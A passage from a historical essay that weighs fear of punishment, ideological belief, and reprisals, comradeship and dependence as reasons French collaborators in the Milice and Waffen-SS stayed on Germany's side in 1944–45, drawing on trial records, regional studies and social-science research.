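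For most of the 113 people Vandenhelsken studied, it was far too high.

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Death sentence in the defendant's absence | 7 |
| Death sentence in the defendant's presence, carried out | 2 |
| Forced labour, from five years to life | 39 |
| Prison, from four months to five years | 50 |
| Acquittal | 11 |

These groups do not include four people. The two men executed were Jean Bassompierre, who had been the Milice's inspector general in the northern zone and a member of the Waffen-SS, and Georges Radici, who had tortured people he arrested. Most of those convicted had their sentences reduced, usually from 1948 onwards.

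Vandenhelsken warns that the group may not be representative. The court for the Paris area passed relatively few death sentences and acquitted more people than most courts did. Courts around Montpellier were much harsher. Men killed in August and September 1944 also never appeared in the Paris court's files, so the 113 are partly a sample of those who survived those months.

The date of a trial could matter more than what the defendant had done. Two miliciens in the group had also worked for Vichy's commission on Jewish affairs. One came to trial in May 1946 and received forced labour for life, while the other, tried in November 1950, received one year in prison. A third man, a former franc-garde, had followed Darnand to Germany. French military security arrested him in Italy in May 1945, and in February 1946 he received a year in prison. If he had surrendered in Annecy in August 1944, he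 might well have been shot. Fleeing with the Germans may have saved his life by delaying his trial, although he could hardly have planned on that.

Courts took some account of conduct. Vandenhelsken cites Virginie Sansico's work on Lyon, where jurors from the start punished Milice chiefs and Waffen-SS men more heavily than ordinary francs-gardes. But membership alone was usually enough for a conviction, and one defence lawyer complained in 1946 that juries gave miliciens very heavy sentences even when nobody could point to a specific act.

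A man choosing what to do in the summer of 1944 knew none of this, so the later purge can't simply be read back into his fears. Those fears weren't foolish just because the sentences of 1946 were mild. If he expected a firing squad, he based his choice on that, even if he later got two years. The killings of the Liberation can also be wrongly read back into earlier decisions. The Toulouse convoy left six days before the executions at Le Grand-Bornand, so they can't explain its departure. News of them could have influenced the same men at Ulm in October, when officers were handing out SS enlistment forms. If it had arrived by then, the collaborationist leaders had good reason to spread it, because it discouraged people from going home.

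### Equally compromised men who chose differently

If past crimes decided who stayed, the men who stayed should have had worse records than those who left. Nobody seems to have compared the two groups for the Milice as a whole. It would be difficult, because the court files have the most information on men who were caught, and defendants did not volunteer crimes that the prosecutor had missed.

In April 1945 some of Krukenberg's men went on fighting while others moved to construction work, and this split is a rough test of this view. All of them had worn SS uniform, so they faced much the same punishment under French law. Some of those who fought may have had worse pasts in France, but many had probably spent the occupation in the Sturmbrigade or the LVF, far from the people who would later judge them. Fear of French justice can explain why none of them simply went home, but it does little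 to explain why only some went on to fight in Berlin.

The people with the most to answer for did not always stay loyal either. Himmler had run the camps and the murder of the Jews, and going by the figures in the table, nobody should have been less likely to seek a deal. Yet he approached the Western Allies because he believed for a while that they would negotiate with him. They refused, and he killed himself in British custody in May 1945.

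## The view that belief kept them loyal

The politics of the Milice's members can explain why they wanted Jean Zay dead, which fear of punishment can't. Zay had been education minister under the Popular Front, the left-wing coalition that came to power in 1936, and his father's family was Jewish. Victor Basch, who was Jewish, had helped to found the coalition. Georges Mandel was a conservative, but he was also Jewish and had opposed the armistice. The far-right press had abused all three men before the war. By 1944 none of them was a danger to the Milice, and their killers seem to have acted on the political quarrels of the 1930s.

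Some collaborationists may also have stayed because they believed in what Germany was fighting for, and thought the fight more urgent as Germany began to lose.

### What they thought they were defending

Anti-communism was the belief they had most in common. According to Barbier, hatred of the Soviet Union allowed rival party leaders to agree on founding the LVF within weeks of Germany invading it. Marcel Déat wrote that Hitler had saved Europe by attacking the "Russian colossus". These men also took the defeat of 1940 as proof that democracy had failed, and wanted France to have a good place in the new Europe Germany was building.

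Antisemitism helped collaborationists who saw the war as a struggle against communism explain why capitalist Britain and the United States were fighting on the Soviet side. They claimed that Jews controlled both Moscow and London, so they took the alliance between the two as confirmation of what they already believed. Giolitto reports that the Milice's enemies included the "Judéo-Saxons", a word that combined Jews and the English-speaking powers into one opponent.

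The Milice adopted the SOL's 21-point programme. Members were to be against Bolshevism and for nationalism, against "Jewish leprosy" and for French purity, and against Freemasonry and for Christian civilisation. Suzanne Caminade, who was barely twenty and ran the girls' youth section in the Tarn, said she had joined because the 21 points matched her feelings completely.

The SS made a similar appeal in the name of Europe. According to Audiat, from the summer of 1943 Paris radio gave out the address of the SS recruiting office ten times a day and presented the SS as a modern order of chivalry. Pierre Piquemal, a 22-year-old from the Pyrenees, was doing his compulsory labour on an Austrian farm when he enlisted that December. He later wrote that serving Europe and defending Christian civilisation had mattered more to him than the dangers of the front.

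For someone with these beliefs, German defeats could be a reason to do more. In June 1942 Laval said on the radio that he wished for a German victory because without it Bolshevism would establish itself everywhere. The German army was then advancing and hardly needed French help, but after Stalingrad the Red Army was moving west. A man who had been content in 1941 to let the Germans deal with the Soviet Union might well have decided two years later that they could not manage alone. Being too compromised to change sides gives a person a reason to stay, but it does not explain why Piquemal, a farm labourer with no known crimes, volunteered for the SS ten months after Stalingrad.

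The fear of a communist France was exaggerated but had some basis. Communists joined de Gaulle's committee in Algiers in April 1944, and their party won about a quarter of the vote in October 1945. But de Gaulle disarmed the communist-led militias, France stayed a democracy, and the communists were out of government by May 1947.

### Darnand's road to the SS

Joseph Darnand is a useful test of this explanation because he first fought against Germany. In July 1918 he took part in a raid behind German lines that brought back prisoners and news of a coming offensive, which made him famous. He fought the Germans again in 1939 and 1940, and escaped after they captured him. Mussolini wanted to annex Nice, Darnand's home, and Berrardelli writes that Darnand saw the SOL as a way to resist the Italians.

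He had been an enemy of communists and of the Republic for years before 1940. Between the wars he belonged to the royalist Action française and then to the Cagoule, a secret organisation that planted bombs and murdered opponents. But his view of Germany changed. By the spring of 1941 he was telling a friend that France had been wrong to fight Germany in 1939. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union that summer pushed him further, because he had regarded both countries as enemies but preferred Germany.

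Belief does not fully explain why Joseph Darnand, the head of the Milice, swore an oath to Hitler in August 1943. He could have gone to the Eastern Front in 1941 with the LVF, a French volunteer force, and did not. When the Vichy government planned to have Milice members join a French unit of the Waffen-SS, he held them back in case the unit had to fight French people. Meanwhile the Resistance was killing his men, and neither Vichy nor the German army would arm them. That summer he promised the SS 400 Milice leaders for its French unit in return for weapons, and he enlisted too. By October only 200 to 300 Milice members had followed him.

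The oath is usually dated to 8 August, but Berrardelli gives 18 August. Audiat puts Darnand's enlistment in October, perhaps because the first group of his men left for Germany that month.

Darnand seems to have joined the SS mainly to get guns. Shortly before, he had talked about going over to the Free French, which a convinced Nazi is unlikely to have done. Still, his older beliefs affected what he wanted the guns for. Many of the resistance fighters killing members of the Milice were communists, and he had been preparing to fight communists since the 1930s. Someone without that history might have responded to the attacks by dissolving the Milice.

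Darnand's statements to his followers are a poor guide to what he believed. In August 1942 he spoke at Lyon about sending SOL men to the Eastern Front. Maxime Célérier de Sanois, an SOL leader who was secretly preparing to fight the Germans, nearly resigned, but Darnand persuaded him to stay by saying the plan was only meant to fool the Germans. Darnand was evidently deceiving someone, but it isn't clear whether it was the Germans or Célérier de Sanois.

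### Believing in the cause and believing in victory

A person can want Germany to win without expecting it to, and these two beliefs affect his choice differently. To tell them apart, the earlier calculation needs one more term, *B*, the value a man places on being loyal to the cause, whoever wins. With *p* still the chance of a German victory, *V* the gain from it, and *S* and *D* the penalties for staying and defecting, staying is better when

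*p*(*V* + *S*) + *B* > *S* − *D*.

A man who expects victory has a high *p*. The minor member in the earlier example had *V* = 10, *S* = 20 and *D* = 2, so even without loyalty he would stay as long as he put Germany's chances above 60 per cent. If he believed that in January 1945, he was badly informed but not knowingly acting against the odds. This view also implies that he would have left once he learned the truth.

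A man who believes in the cause has a high *B*, which does not fall when Germany loses a battle. When Germany's chance of winning is 5 per cent, the minor member would stay only if *B* were above 16.5. Loyalty would have to be worth almost as much to him as avoiding the penalty of 20 for staying and losing. Some people do value loyalty that much, but it seems unlikely in someone who joined the Milice for the meetings.

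Wanting Germany to win is not enough to make *B* large, because one rifleman hardly changes the result of a war. Suppose a milicien valued saving France from communism at 1,000, and his staying raised Germany's chances of winning by one in a million. That would add only 0.001 to the value of staying. For *B* to be large, he must either feel a duty to the cause to fight even if it makes no difference, or greatly overestimate his effect on the war.

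Anti-communism could also keep him loyal by changing what he expected to happen if he left. If he thought that a communist government would shoot people like him whatever they did, he might put *D* at 19. The right side of the inequality would then be 1. At a 5 per cent chance of victory the left side is 1.5, so he would stay even without any feeling of loyalty. He would behave like a known killer with no way back, although he had killed nobody. The Milice's certainty about a communist France may have kept men loyal mainly in this way. Credible evidence that de Gaulle would not shoot him could have won such a man over, but it would have made little difference to someone who stayed out of duty.

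### What they expected between 1943 and 1945

*Je suis partout*, a violently antisemitic Paris weekly, provides one of the clearest examples of the difference. Its leading editor, Robert Brasillach, admired Nazism but concluded after Mussolini's fall that Germany would probably lose. He left in August 1943 because he did not want to tell his readers otherwise. His colleague Lucien Rebatet stayed. On 28 July 1944, as the Americans were breaking out of Normandy, Rebatet published an article on loyalty to National Socialism, declaring his admiration for Hitler. He soon left for Sigmaringen. Brasillach remained in Paris, gave himself up and was executed by firing squad in February 1945.

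Brasillach and Rebatet both still believed in fascism after 1943, though Brasillach no longer expected Germany to win. Rebatet's article is better evidence of belief than the memoirs of SS veterans, because he published it when expressing such views had become dangerous.

Much of the other evidence about expectations concerns what propagandists promised. They had three main hopes to offer.

The first was new weapons, which did exist. V-1 flying bombs began hitting London on 13 June 1944, a week after the landings, and V-2 rockets began falling on the Paris area and London on 8 September. They killed thousands of people without slowing the Allied armies, but an exile who depended on Luchaire's radio station for news could reasonably have thought that even better weapons were on the way.

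A second hope was a German counter-offensive, which came in the Ardennes on 16 December. Accounts of Sigmaringen describe excited talk that month of returning to Paris. Doriot presumably began planning his Liberation Committee while the offensive still looked promising.

The third was a break between the Allies. On 12 December Hitler told his commanders that the coalition of capitalist and communist states was so unnatural that it could suddenly fall apart, and that a heavy enough blow might cause this. When Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, Goebbels telephoned Hitler to congratulate him. Himmler was trying to exploit the same supposed division when he drove past the French volunteers two weeks later. The alliance did break down, but about two years after the Third Reich fell.

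It is harder to establish how many French collaborationists believed any of this. Allied interrogators regularly questioned German prisoners about their morale. In the results that Gurfein and Janowitz published in 1946, well over half the prisoners still expressed confidence in Hitler in January 1945, but only about a third did by March. Nobody seems to have asked the French in Germany, who lived among people with these opinions. Confidence in Hitler is also not quite the same as expecting him to win.

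Some collaborators also seem to have lost hope much earlier. On 5 March 1944 the authorities ordered members of the Milice, the LVF and the French SS to attend a speech in Paris by Léon Degrelle, the Belgian SS officer. Audiat writes that they clapped as if he were giving their funeral oration, and felt they could no longer get out of the trap they had walked into. Audiat despised these men and published his account in 1946, so some of the thoughts he attributes to them may be his own. But if he was right, part of the audience had given up on victory three months before the landings and was still turning up.

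The exiles' hopes could have been a result of staying as well as a reason for it. A man at Ulm in December 1944 could not easily go home, and it was more pleasant to believe the Ardennes offensive would succeed than to think about a trial. Expecting victory probably explains some of the loyalty of 1943 and early 1944, when Germany still held most of Europe. It explains very little about the men who drove into Berlin in late April 1945, after losing most of their division.

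### Towns that had served under Pétain

Most evidence about collaborators' beliefs comes from what they said about themselves. *Heroes and Villains* (Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, 2023) instead examines whether towns with a connection to Pétain produced more collaborators, a method that does not depend on anyone's honesty.

In 1916 the French army rotated its regiments through the battle of Verdun so that no unit stayed too long. Pétain commanded there from late February until the beginning of May. Whether a regiment served under him or his successor depended largely on when it was rotated in, which had nothing to do with the politics of the men's home towns. According to Cagé and colleagues, 53 per cent of the French line regiments served at Verdun under Pétain. The economists linked each regiment to its home municipalities, so they could compare towns whose regiments had served under him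 with towns whose regiments had not.

*Heroes and Villains* counts collaborators by town, using declassified French intelligence files on 95,314 people. Towns linked to Pétain had 7 per cent more collaborators per head. The increase was similar for joining fascist parties, serving in German forces, joining paramilitary groups that hunted Jews and Resistance members, and collaborating economically. The effect also extended beyond the veterans, which suggests that they influenced their families and neighbours.

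The effect is small in absolute terms. France had a little over 41 million people before the war, so 95,314 collaborators would be about 23 for every 10,000 inhabitants. An increase of 7 per cent is fewer than two more people per 10,000, so most collaboration must have had other causes.

Maurice Peyreigne is the kind of person the economists had in mind. He had served under Pétain in the trenches at Verdun, and he told investigators in 1944 that he had joined the SOL at 48 because he trusted Pétain. In Berrardelli's files, 75 SOL men gave Pétain as their reason for joining.

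The comparison depends on the towns having been alike before the war. Cagé and colleagues consider them similar, though the online appendix to *Heroes and Villains* shows some small differences. Within the same department, districts linked to Pétain had slightly more schools in 1873, and the share of schools in bad condition was about two percentage points higher. Comparing many characteristics will turn up a few such differences by chance, and it is hard to see how worse school buildings would have led people to become fascists 70 years later.

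Critics in France have disputed whether the connection is causal. The debate was mostly in French until Thomas Blanchet told the statistician Andrew Gelman about it, and Gelman discussed it in a blog post, *Heroes and Villains* (2024). The economists defended their data and methods and conceded only one small error, which an editor had introduced into a popular version of the article.

One possible weakness is that by 1916 the army was replacing its dead with men from wherever it could, so a regiment's home towns no longer supplied all its soldiers. This would normally make a real effect harder to detect rather than create a false one, but it also leaves less certainty that the effect came through returning veterans.

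The study is most useful for showing that authoritarian politics came before collaboration, at least in the towns linked to Pétain. France held no national elections between 1936 and the end of the occupation, and these towns had already begun to vote differently before the war, particularly once Pétain had openly taken up authoritarian views.

The economists' study is much weaker evidence about who stayed, because they counted the collaborators a town had produced. A man who joined a party in 1941 and soon lost interest could be counted alongside one who died in Berlin. Loyalty to Pétain should also have led the hard core to stop eventually, because he condemned the Milice in August 1944 and then refused to govern at Sigmaringen.

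### The reasons people gave for joining

Many miliciens seem to have had no strong beliefs, which is an objection to this explanation. Berrardelli could establish the motives of 626 of the 1,560 people who joined the Milice in the Toulouse region, and compared these recruits with the SOL.

| Recorded motive | SOL | Milice |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal, such as patriotism or loyalty to Pétain | 36% | 23% |
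| Fighting the Germans later | 31% | Not listed |
| Personal interest, including escape from labour in Germany | 7% | 39% |
| Influence of family, friends or superiors | 23% | 30% |
| Other | 3% | 8% |

Of the 626 people, 194 had joined to escape compulsory labour in Germany. Others needed money. Georges Bordessoule, the eldest of seven children whose father had died, joined at 17 on 1 June 1944 to support his siblings. The Milice mobilised him a few days later. René Mirande, who had been in prison for theft, joined to avoid another sentence and stayed nine months for the free meals.

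Even the idealists were not obviously fighting for Hitler's Europe. Of the 141 idealists in the Milice, 92 wanted to restore France, 25 wanted to keep order against the maquis, 14 liked the Milice's social work and ten hoped it would become a new French army. Anti-communism hardly appears among the motives, although three of the 125 women whose motives are known mentioned it.

These people were answering French investigators, usually between 1944 and 1946, when communists sat in the government. A defendant had good reason to talk about his hungry family or his love of France, and to keep quiet about any wish to defend Europe from Bolshevism. Berrardelli checked the accounts against witnesses where possible, but it is easier for a witness to confirm that a man was poor than that he had no political opinions. The real share of believers was therefore probably higher than 23 per cent, though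 nobody can say by how much.

A person's reason for joining may also differ from his reason for staying. The labour exemption was mainly for young men who entered the full-time Franc-Garde at Vichy, and the Toulouse region could exempt 180 of them. Berrardelli found files on 72, of whom 33 went to Vichy. The Milice's chiefs sent another 14 to work in Germany anyway, mostly for refusing to go to Vichy. The other 25 stayed in local posts, resigned, joined the LVF or had already left. So a young man who wanted only to avoid factory work could end up armed and living in barracks, in the part of the Milice that did most of the fighting.

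Self-interest explains why people joined the Milice late in the war much better than why they stayed loyal to the end. By the end of August 1944, nobody was sending young men from Toulouse to German factories, and a Vichy salary was not worth much. People who had joined to avoid the factories or earn the salary should have dropped out, and most of the region's remaining members did stay behind when the convoy left. Those who went with it needed another reason, which could equally have been belief or fear. Belief did not necessarily keep people in, since many members resigned because the Milice had betrayed their ideals.

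### Whether belief followed the acts

A young man who joined for the exemption and then helped to shoot a prisoner might have come to believe in the cause afterwards. In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when two of their thoughts conflict, as "I am a decent person" does with "I shot an unarmed man". The young man can't undo the shooting, so the easiest way to reduce the discomfort may be to decide that the prisoner was a terrorist who deserved it, which would make the next shooting easier for him.

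In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a boring task, then paid some of them to tell the next person that it was fun. Students paid one dollar later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid twenty. Festinger argued that twenty dollars was a good enough reason to lie, while the students paid one dollar had to persuade themselves that they had not really lied.

The theory would fit the exiles particularly well if it also applied to failed predictions. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, the most committed members responded to the failure by believing more firmly and looking for converts. The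 French at Sigmaringen met two conditions the book gives for this response: they had taken steps that were hard to reverse, and they had fellow believers around them.

But Thomas Kelly, in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), used newly unsealed archives to argue that the book's central claims are false. The group had been looking for converts well before the predicted date of the flood. After that date passed, Martin recanted and the group soon broke up. The researchers had also interfered with the group by fabricating psychic messages, and Riecken, whom its members took for a spiritual authority, later admitted that he had helped to bring about the climax. Kelly's account removes the best-known case of people becoming more committed after a failed prediction, though it does not show that this never happens. Historians should stop citing the case to explain why fascists became more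 fanatical in 1945.

The laboratory evidence is also weaker than it once seemed. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the same experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. Some people wrote an essay arguing against their own opinion after the researchers stressed that they were free to refuse. Others had little choice about writing one, and a third group wrote about a neutral topic. According to the theory, those who felt free to refuse should have changed their opinions most, because they could not tell themselves they had been forced. But they did not differ significantly from those with little choice.

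However, people who wrote against their own opinion ended up closer to the position they had argued for than people who wrote the neutral essay. Acting against one's views may therefore shift them, but perhaps for a simpler reason, such as thinking of arguments for the other side. Miliciens had many chances to do this, since the organisation held regular lectures and sold its own newspaper. Writing an essay is also so unlike killing someone that a result in either direction would be weak evidence about how serving in a firing squad affects a person's beliefs.

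In the cases with the clearest dates, the collaborators held their beliefs before they collaborated. Darnand was hostile to communists and the Republic well before he had any collaboration to justify, and Rebatet was publishing antisemitic articles in the 1930s. Paul Touvier's case is less clear. At his trial in 1994, the court heard antisemitic remarks from a notebook he had kept in the 1980s, forty years after Germany's defeat, when he had nothing to gain from them. He may already have hated Jews when he chose the seven prisoners at Rillieux, or his hatred may have grown because he had chosen them.

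Self-justification is most plausible as an explanation for the young men who joined the Milice to avoid being sent to a factory, because they had the least reason to believe in the cause beforehand. Testing this would require knowing what they thought before and after their first operation. Their court files usually don't record this, because they begin after the men had left the Milice, when they were telling investigators that they had never believed in the cause.

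## The view that reprisals, comrades and dependence on Germany held them

A young man who joined the Milice to avoid working in a German factory may never have believed in its cause. He could still have stayed because he was safer in barracks than at home, because his father served in the same unit, or because his chief would not let him leave. On this view, most people in his position would have stayed too, regardless of what they thought about Germany or what they had done.

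### Attacks by the Resistance

Résistants shot the first milicien, Paul de Gassovski, in Marseille on 24 April 1943, less than three months after Laval founded the Milice. By late November the press had counted 25 killed and 27 wounded. This was a small share of an organisation with perhaps 30,000 names on its lists, but the attackers usually chose chiefs and active members, so a well-known local milicien was in much more danger than the average member.

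The danger grew in 1944. In the Toulouse region, which had about 2,700 members in all, Berrardelli counts at least 84 miliciens assassinated by August, or about one in 32. Only 18 died fighting the Resistance. The Milice's leaders clearly thought barracks were safer, though these figures don't prove it, since far more members lived at home. In June they began moving families to safer places, and on 11 July the regional chief ordered all his people to gather in Toulouse because those in the countryside were easy targets. The forty or so active members from the Lot had already arrived, three days after résistants killed their chief.

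Resigning could also make a man safer, if the Resistance knew and cared that he had resigned. In September 1943 more than 200 people in the Haute-Garonne, most of them miliciens, received letters, supposedly from communist résistants, telling them to resign by 1 October or die. Berrardelli found 26 resignations after these letters but puts the real number at 150 or more. According to a police inquiry, the Milice had written the letters itself. Its regional chief, Pierre Lacomme, wanted to get rid of half-hearted members, and in October the Milice wrote to those who had left, calling them cowards.

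Threats in 1943 drove many people out while they could still leave easily. Those who remained were braver or more committed, or doubted that resigning would protect them. Actual attacks in 1944 may have united them instead.

### How the attacks pushed Darnand towards the SS

Miliciens under attack wanted guns, but for most of 1943 neither Vichy nor the German army would supply them. Laval and his police chief, Bousquet, had little reason to arm a rival force. According to Vandenhelsken, the German military command in France was hostile to the Milice and had to accept its expansion into the northern zone. The Germans also had some reason to worry about where the guns would end up, because several early Milice leaders had been planning to fight them.

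The SS was the remaining source of weapons, and it would trade them for French recruits. Audiat, in *Waffen SS et Milice*, writes that Darnand enlisted to draw the Milice after him, but few followed. Berrardelli found only 31 miliciens from the Toulouse region who joined the Waffen-SS before the retreat. The Milice got weapons anyway, and *L'impitoyable guerre civile*, a history of these years, dates this change to November 1943.

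Darnand's case is good evidence that circumstances mattered, because his opinions can hardly have changed as fast that summer as his need for guns did. The attacks therefore helped tie the Milice to the part of the German state most willing to use it against French people.

Reprisals also affected how members proved their loyalty to one another. According to *L'impitoyable guerre civile*, after the tenth death miliciens drew lots to decide who would take revenge. The man chosen might have killed because his comrades expected it and he did not want to look like a coward. He then had a crime to answer for, so their pressure had also made it harder for him to leave.

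Belgian collaborationists reacted similarly. On 17 August 1944 resistance members near Charleroi killed an official of Rex, Degrelle's party, along with members of his family. Rexist paramilitaries killed 27 civilians in revenge that day and the next, although the Allies were only about two weeks away.

### The killing of Philippe Henriot

Henriot, the propaganda minister, belonged to the Milice and was probably the most effective speaker on Vichy's radio. Before dawn on 28 June 1944, Resistance fighters disguised as members of the Milice got into his flat at the ministry in Paris and shot him dead, but spared his wife, who was in the room.

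An ordinary milicien could not feel safe at home if the Resistance could reach a minister in his own ministry. The disguise also meant that he could not trust everyone who wore his uniform. Two weeks earlier, Gilbert Sarret, a résistant who had infiltrated the Milice, had offered to lead its chief in the Tarn-et-Garonne to some Resistance leaders. The chief and a companion followed him on a motorcycle with a sidecar, and résistants captured, tried and shot both the same day.

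Such fear gives people a reason to rely on the few comrades they know well. It also helps explain why the revenge at Rillieux came so quickly, the next morning. But it is hard to tell whether Henriot's death made anyone more loyal. The Milice had called up its part-time volunteers three weeks earlier, and by late June many chiefs were refusing all resignations, so a man who was still serving in July may have stayed only because he was not allowed to leave.

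### Families and barracks

For many miliciens, quitting the Milice would have meant leaving relatives behind in it. Berrardelli found 265 families in the Toulouse region with more than one member in the Milice. Together they supplied 653 members, roughly a quarter of the region's total. Most of these families supplied two, usually a husband and wife. Louis Pendaries, a chief in the Tarn-et-Garonne, enrolled six of his relatives, including his fourteen-year-old son. In July 1944 three brothers called Blanc, aged sixteen, fifteen and thirteen, joined their father in the full-time Franc-Garde.

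Some of this membership was padding, since each department's monthly funds depended on how many members it had, and chiefs therefore had a reason to sign up wives and children who would never do anything. But a wife's membership card still exposed her to revenge, and her husband would not protect her by resigning alone.

Families could also pull people out. Claude Bassier, a nineteen-year-old student from the Basses-Pyrénées, had reported three people to the Germans. His father learned that he was in the Milice only when it called him up. His father then ordered him to leave his barracks. Bassier obeyed and joined the maquis his brother was already in.

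The francs-gardes lived in barracks, away from people like Bassier's father. They were grouped in small units, the smallest a five-man "hand". About six hands made up a platoon of 35, and larger companies had about 130 men. The Milice could not fill its company at Foix with members from the Ariège, so it brought in 89 men from other departments. These men had no neighbours in Foix to hide them and depended on their units for food, companionship and protection.

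### What makes soldiers keep fighting

The best-known study of this kind of loyalty is *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948), by the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, who had both worked in Allied intelligence. They investigated why German soldiers had gone on fighting when the war was clearly lost, using interrogations of prisoners at the front, longer psychological interviews behind the lines, captured documents, and regular opinion surveys of prisoners.

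They concluded that political belief mattered less than the small group a soldier lived with. He usually kept fighting as long as his squad or section gave him food, protection, affection and respect, and he felt that the others were counting on him. One captured sergeant laughed when an interrogator asked about his men's politics, and said that they thought about surviving until the next day and going home. Deserters had often never fitted into their group. When a retreat broke up a unit, men who had fought hard the week before surrendered.

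Shils and Janowitz thought belief played some part. They estimated that about 10 to 15 per cent of enlisted men were convinced Nazis, and thought that a few such men helped to hold a unit together. Prisoners also had reasons to tell Allied interrogators that they had no interest in politics, so belief may have mattered more than they admitted.

In *The Eastern Front, 1941–45* (1985) and *Hitler's Army* (1991), the historian Omer Bartov challenged this argument. The divisions he studied had suffered enormous losses fighting the Soviet Union. Most of a soldier's original comrades were soon dead or in hospital and strangers had replaced them, so small groups seldom lasted long enough to explain why the divisions kept fighting. Bartov attributed their persistence mainly to Nazi ideology and very harsh discipline, together with the freedom that officers gave their men to mistreat civilians and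 prisoners.

Christoph Rass later examined the personnel records of another Eastern Front division, the 253rd Infantry, and found that the army tried to recruit men from the same region and to send the wounded back to their old units. Small groups of comrades may therefore have held together better than Bartov thought. Most of the prisoners Shils and Janowitz wrote about had fought in the West, where conditions were different. Small groups probably mattered a great deal in some units and very little in others.

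Bartov's objection applies well to Charlemagne, which lost about a third of its men in its first engagement and whose officers then mixed the survivors together. It applies less to the Milice in France, because its units lost few men in combat. However, in four of the nine departments around Toulouse, the full-time units were formed only after 8 June 1944. Their members had lived together in barracks for about ten weeks when the retreat began, though some were old friends or relatives.

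Small groups could also leave together. In the summer of 1944 the miliciens of Laplume, in the Lot-et-Garonne, resigned in a joint letter because they did not want to fight other Frenchmen. At Hauterive the members of one platoon resigned one after another, following their leader, David Alba. Loyalty to comrades therefore made people more likely to do what the others did, and whether that meant staying depended a lot on what the first few, especially the leader, decided.

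### Force and dependence

Roger Laffont, a 36-year-old butcher in the Tarn-et-Garonne, mostly attended the Milice's meetings on social questions. When the Milice offered him weapons to defend himself in April 1944, he sent in his resignation but got no reply. After the landings the new departmental chief, Gabriel Dumontier, called him up, and Laffont refused three times. On 14 July miliciens took him away, threatened to send him to Germany, and imprisoned him when he still refused. Dumontier imprisoned about ten men for refusing to carry arms.

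Elsewhere the threats went further. When six local leaders in the Lot-et-Garonne asked for a less aggressive departmental chief, a senior milicien came and publicly warned them that the Milice would shoot anyone who rebelled. The LVF's office staff in France were ordered to put themselves at the Milice's disposal or go to the Eastern Front. Berrardelli found that very few chose the front.

But the Milice could not force most of its members to fight. On paper it could call up 10,400 part-time volunteers across France in June 1944, though only about a third seem to have answered. It could not arrest the thousands who stayed at home, particularly where the police were going over to the Resistance.

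This changed once the miliciens were in Germany. A Frenchman there needed German papers, ration cards and somewhere to live, and a foreign worker who left his job without permission risked being sent to a punishment camp. Their families were scattered across the country in poor conditions, so a man who ran away might never find his wife and children again. The Germans also decided who could serve where. Gustave Havre, a nineteen-year-old from the Toulouse region, gladly volunteered for the Waffen-SS, but it threw him out after he told a doctor that his mother came from Martinique.

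A man who signed an SS enlistment form came under German military law. During the war, German courts had at least 15,000 German soldiers executed, many of them deserters, compared with 48 in the First World War. In Berlin in April 1945, patrols hanged men they suspected of running away. For a soldier already in the city, fighting beside his comrades may well have seemed safer than trying to leave them.

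Many therefore tried to get out of serving by permitted means. Yves Doumerc, a teacher with severe curvature of the spine, went through four medical examinations before doctors excused him from the Charlemagne division. Of the 362 people from the Toulouse region whom Berrardelli traced to Germany, 147 ended up in the division, including a father and son, François and René Faytis. They made up most of the fit men of military age. They had depended on Germany for their escape and could hardly refuse its demands.

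### The retreat as a test

A collaborator's crimes and beliefs stayed with him as he moved, but his circumstances changed. If circumstances kept him on the German side, we would expect him to leave when he was alone, when he was near people who would hide him, or when his unit broke up. The retreat from Toulouse in August 1944 is a rough test of this.

Most members never set out, and several dozen hid with friends or distant relatives until they thought it safe to go home. This fits the prediction, but also the other explanations. Those who left were mainly full-time francs-gardes, who had the strongest ties to their units and, in many cases, the most to answer for.

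The convoy is better evidence because its members had already decided to go. Nearly a third of the 533 people Berrardelli traced dropped out before reaching Germany.

| Where they left the convoy | People | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Montpellier | 44 | An early stop in a large city |
| Montélimar | 20 | Air attacks had broken up the column |
| Lyon | 26 | A large city, where the men had expected to find their families |
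| Elsewhere | 81 | Various |

These people's pasts had not changed in the few days between Toulouse and Montpellier, so fear of punishment and belief in the cause can't easily explain why they set out with the convoy and then left it, although some may have joined only to get away from their home town.

If the break-up of a unit was enough to make people leave, more should have left at Montélimar, but the fighting there made leaving dangerous. Louis Salles continued north with a small group, took a side road around burning lorries, and lost consciousness after an aircraft strafed him. Infantry found him hours later. In Montpellier or Lyon, by contrast, a man could change his clothes and disappear into a crowd.

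Compromised men could be safer among strangers, so the prediction about neighbours also needs correcting. Jean Darvoy, a young Paris policeman, had helped to arrest two résistants in the Ariège, one of whom died under interrogation. That record would have been a good reason to stay with the Milice, but he slipped away from the convoy and joined the Resistance at Montpellier, where nobody knew about it. He then served so well in the French army that the police did not find him until October 1945. Léon Dupin, from the Gers, left in the Aude and found work in a garage in the Basses-Pyrénées.

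Most of the party from Pau went no further than Bordeaux, but this is weak evidence that men chose their families over their unit. The party included the wives and children whom the commander had refused to take, so its numbers would have fallen sharply even if every man had continued.

The French who went to Berlin in April 1945 are harder to explain in this way. Their division had fallen apart, Krukenberg had offered them other work, and the roads to the west were open, so reprisals and German force don't explain why they volunteered. Comradeship might explain it, since the men had survived Pomerania together and each could see who else was getting into the lorries.

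## Whether a way out would have changed their choice

The effect of an offer of clemency would have depended on which of the three explanations is right. If the hard core stayed because they expected to be executed, a promise to spare their lives should have drawn many of them away. If they stayed out of belief, the promise should have made little difference. If ties to comrades and dependence on Germany kept them there, it would have helped only those who could escape to accept it.

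De Gaulle's side seems never to have offered the Milice as a whole a way out, so there was no clear test of whether one would have changed its members' choices. The closest cases are Pierre Pucheu, a former Vichy minister who crossed to North Africa on a promise of safe conduct, and Darnand, who reportedly thought about joining the Free French before he joined the SS.

### Pierre Pucheu changes sides

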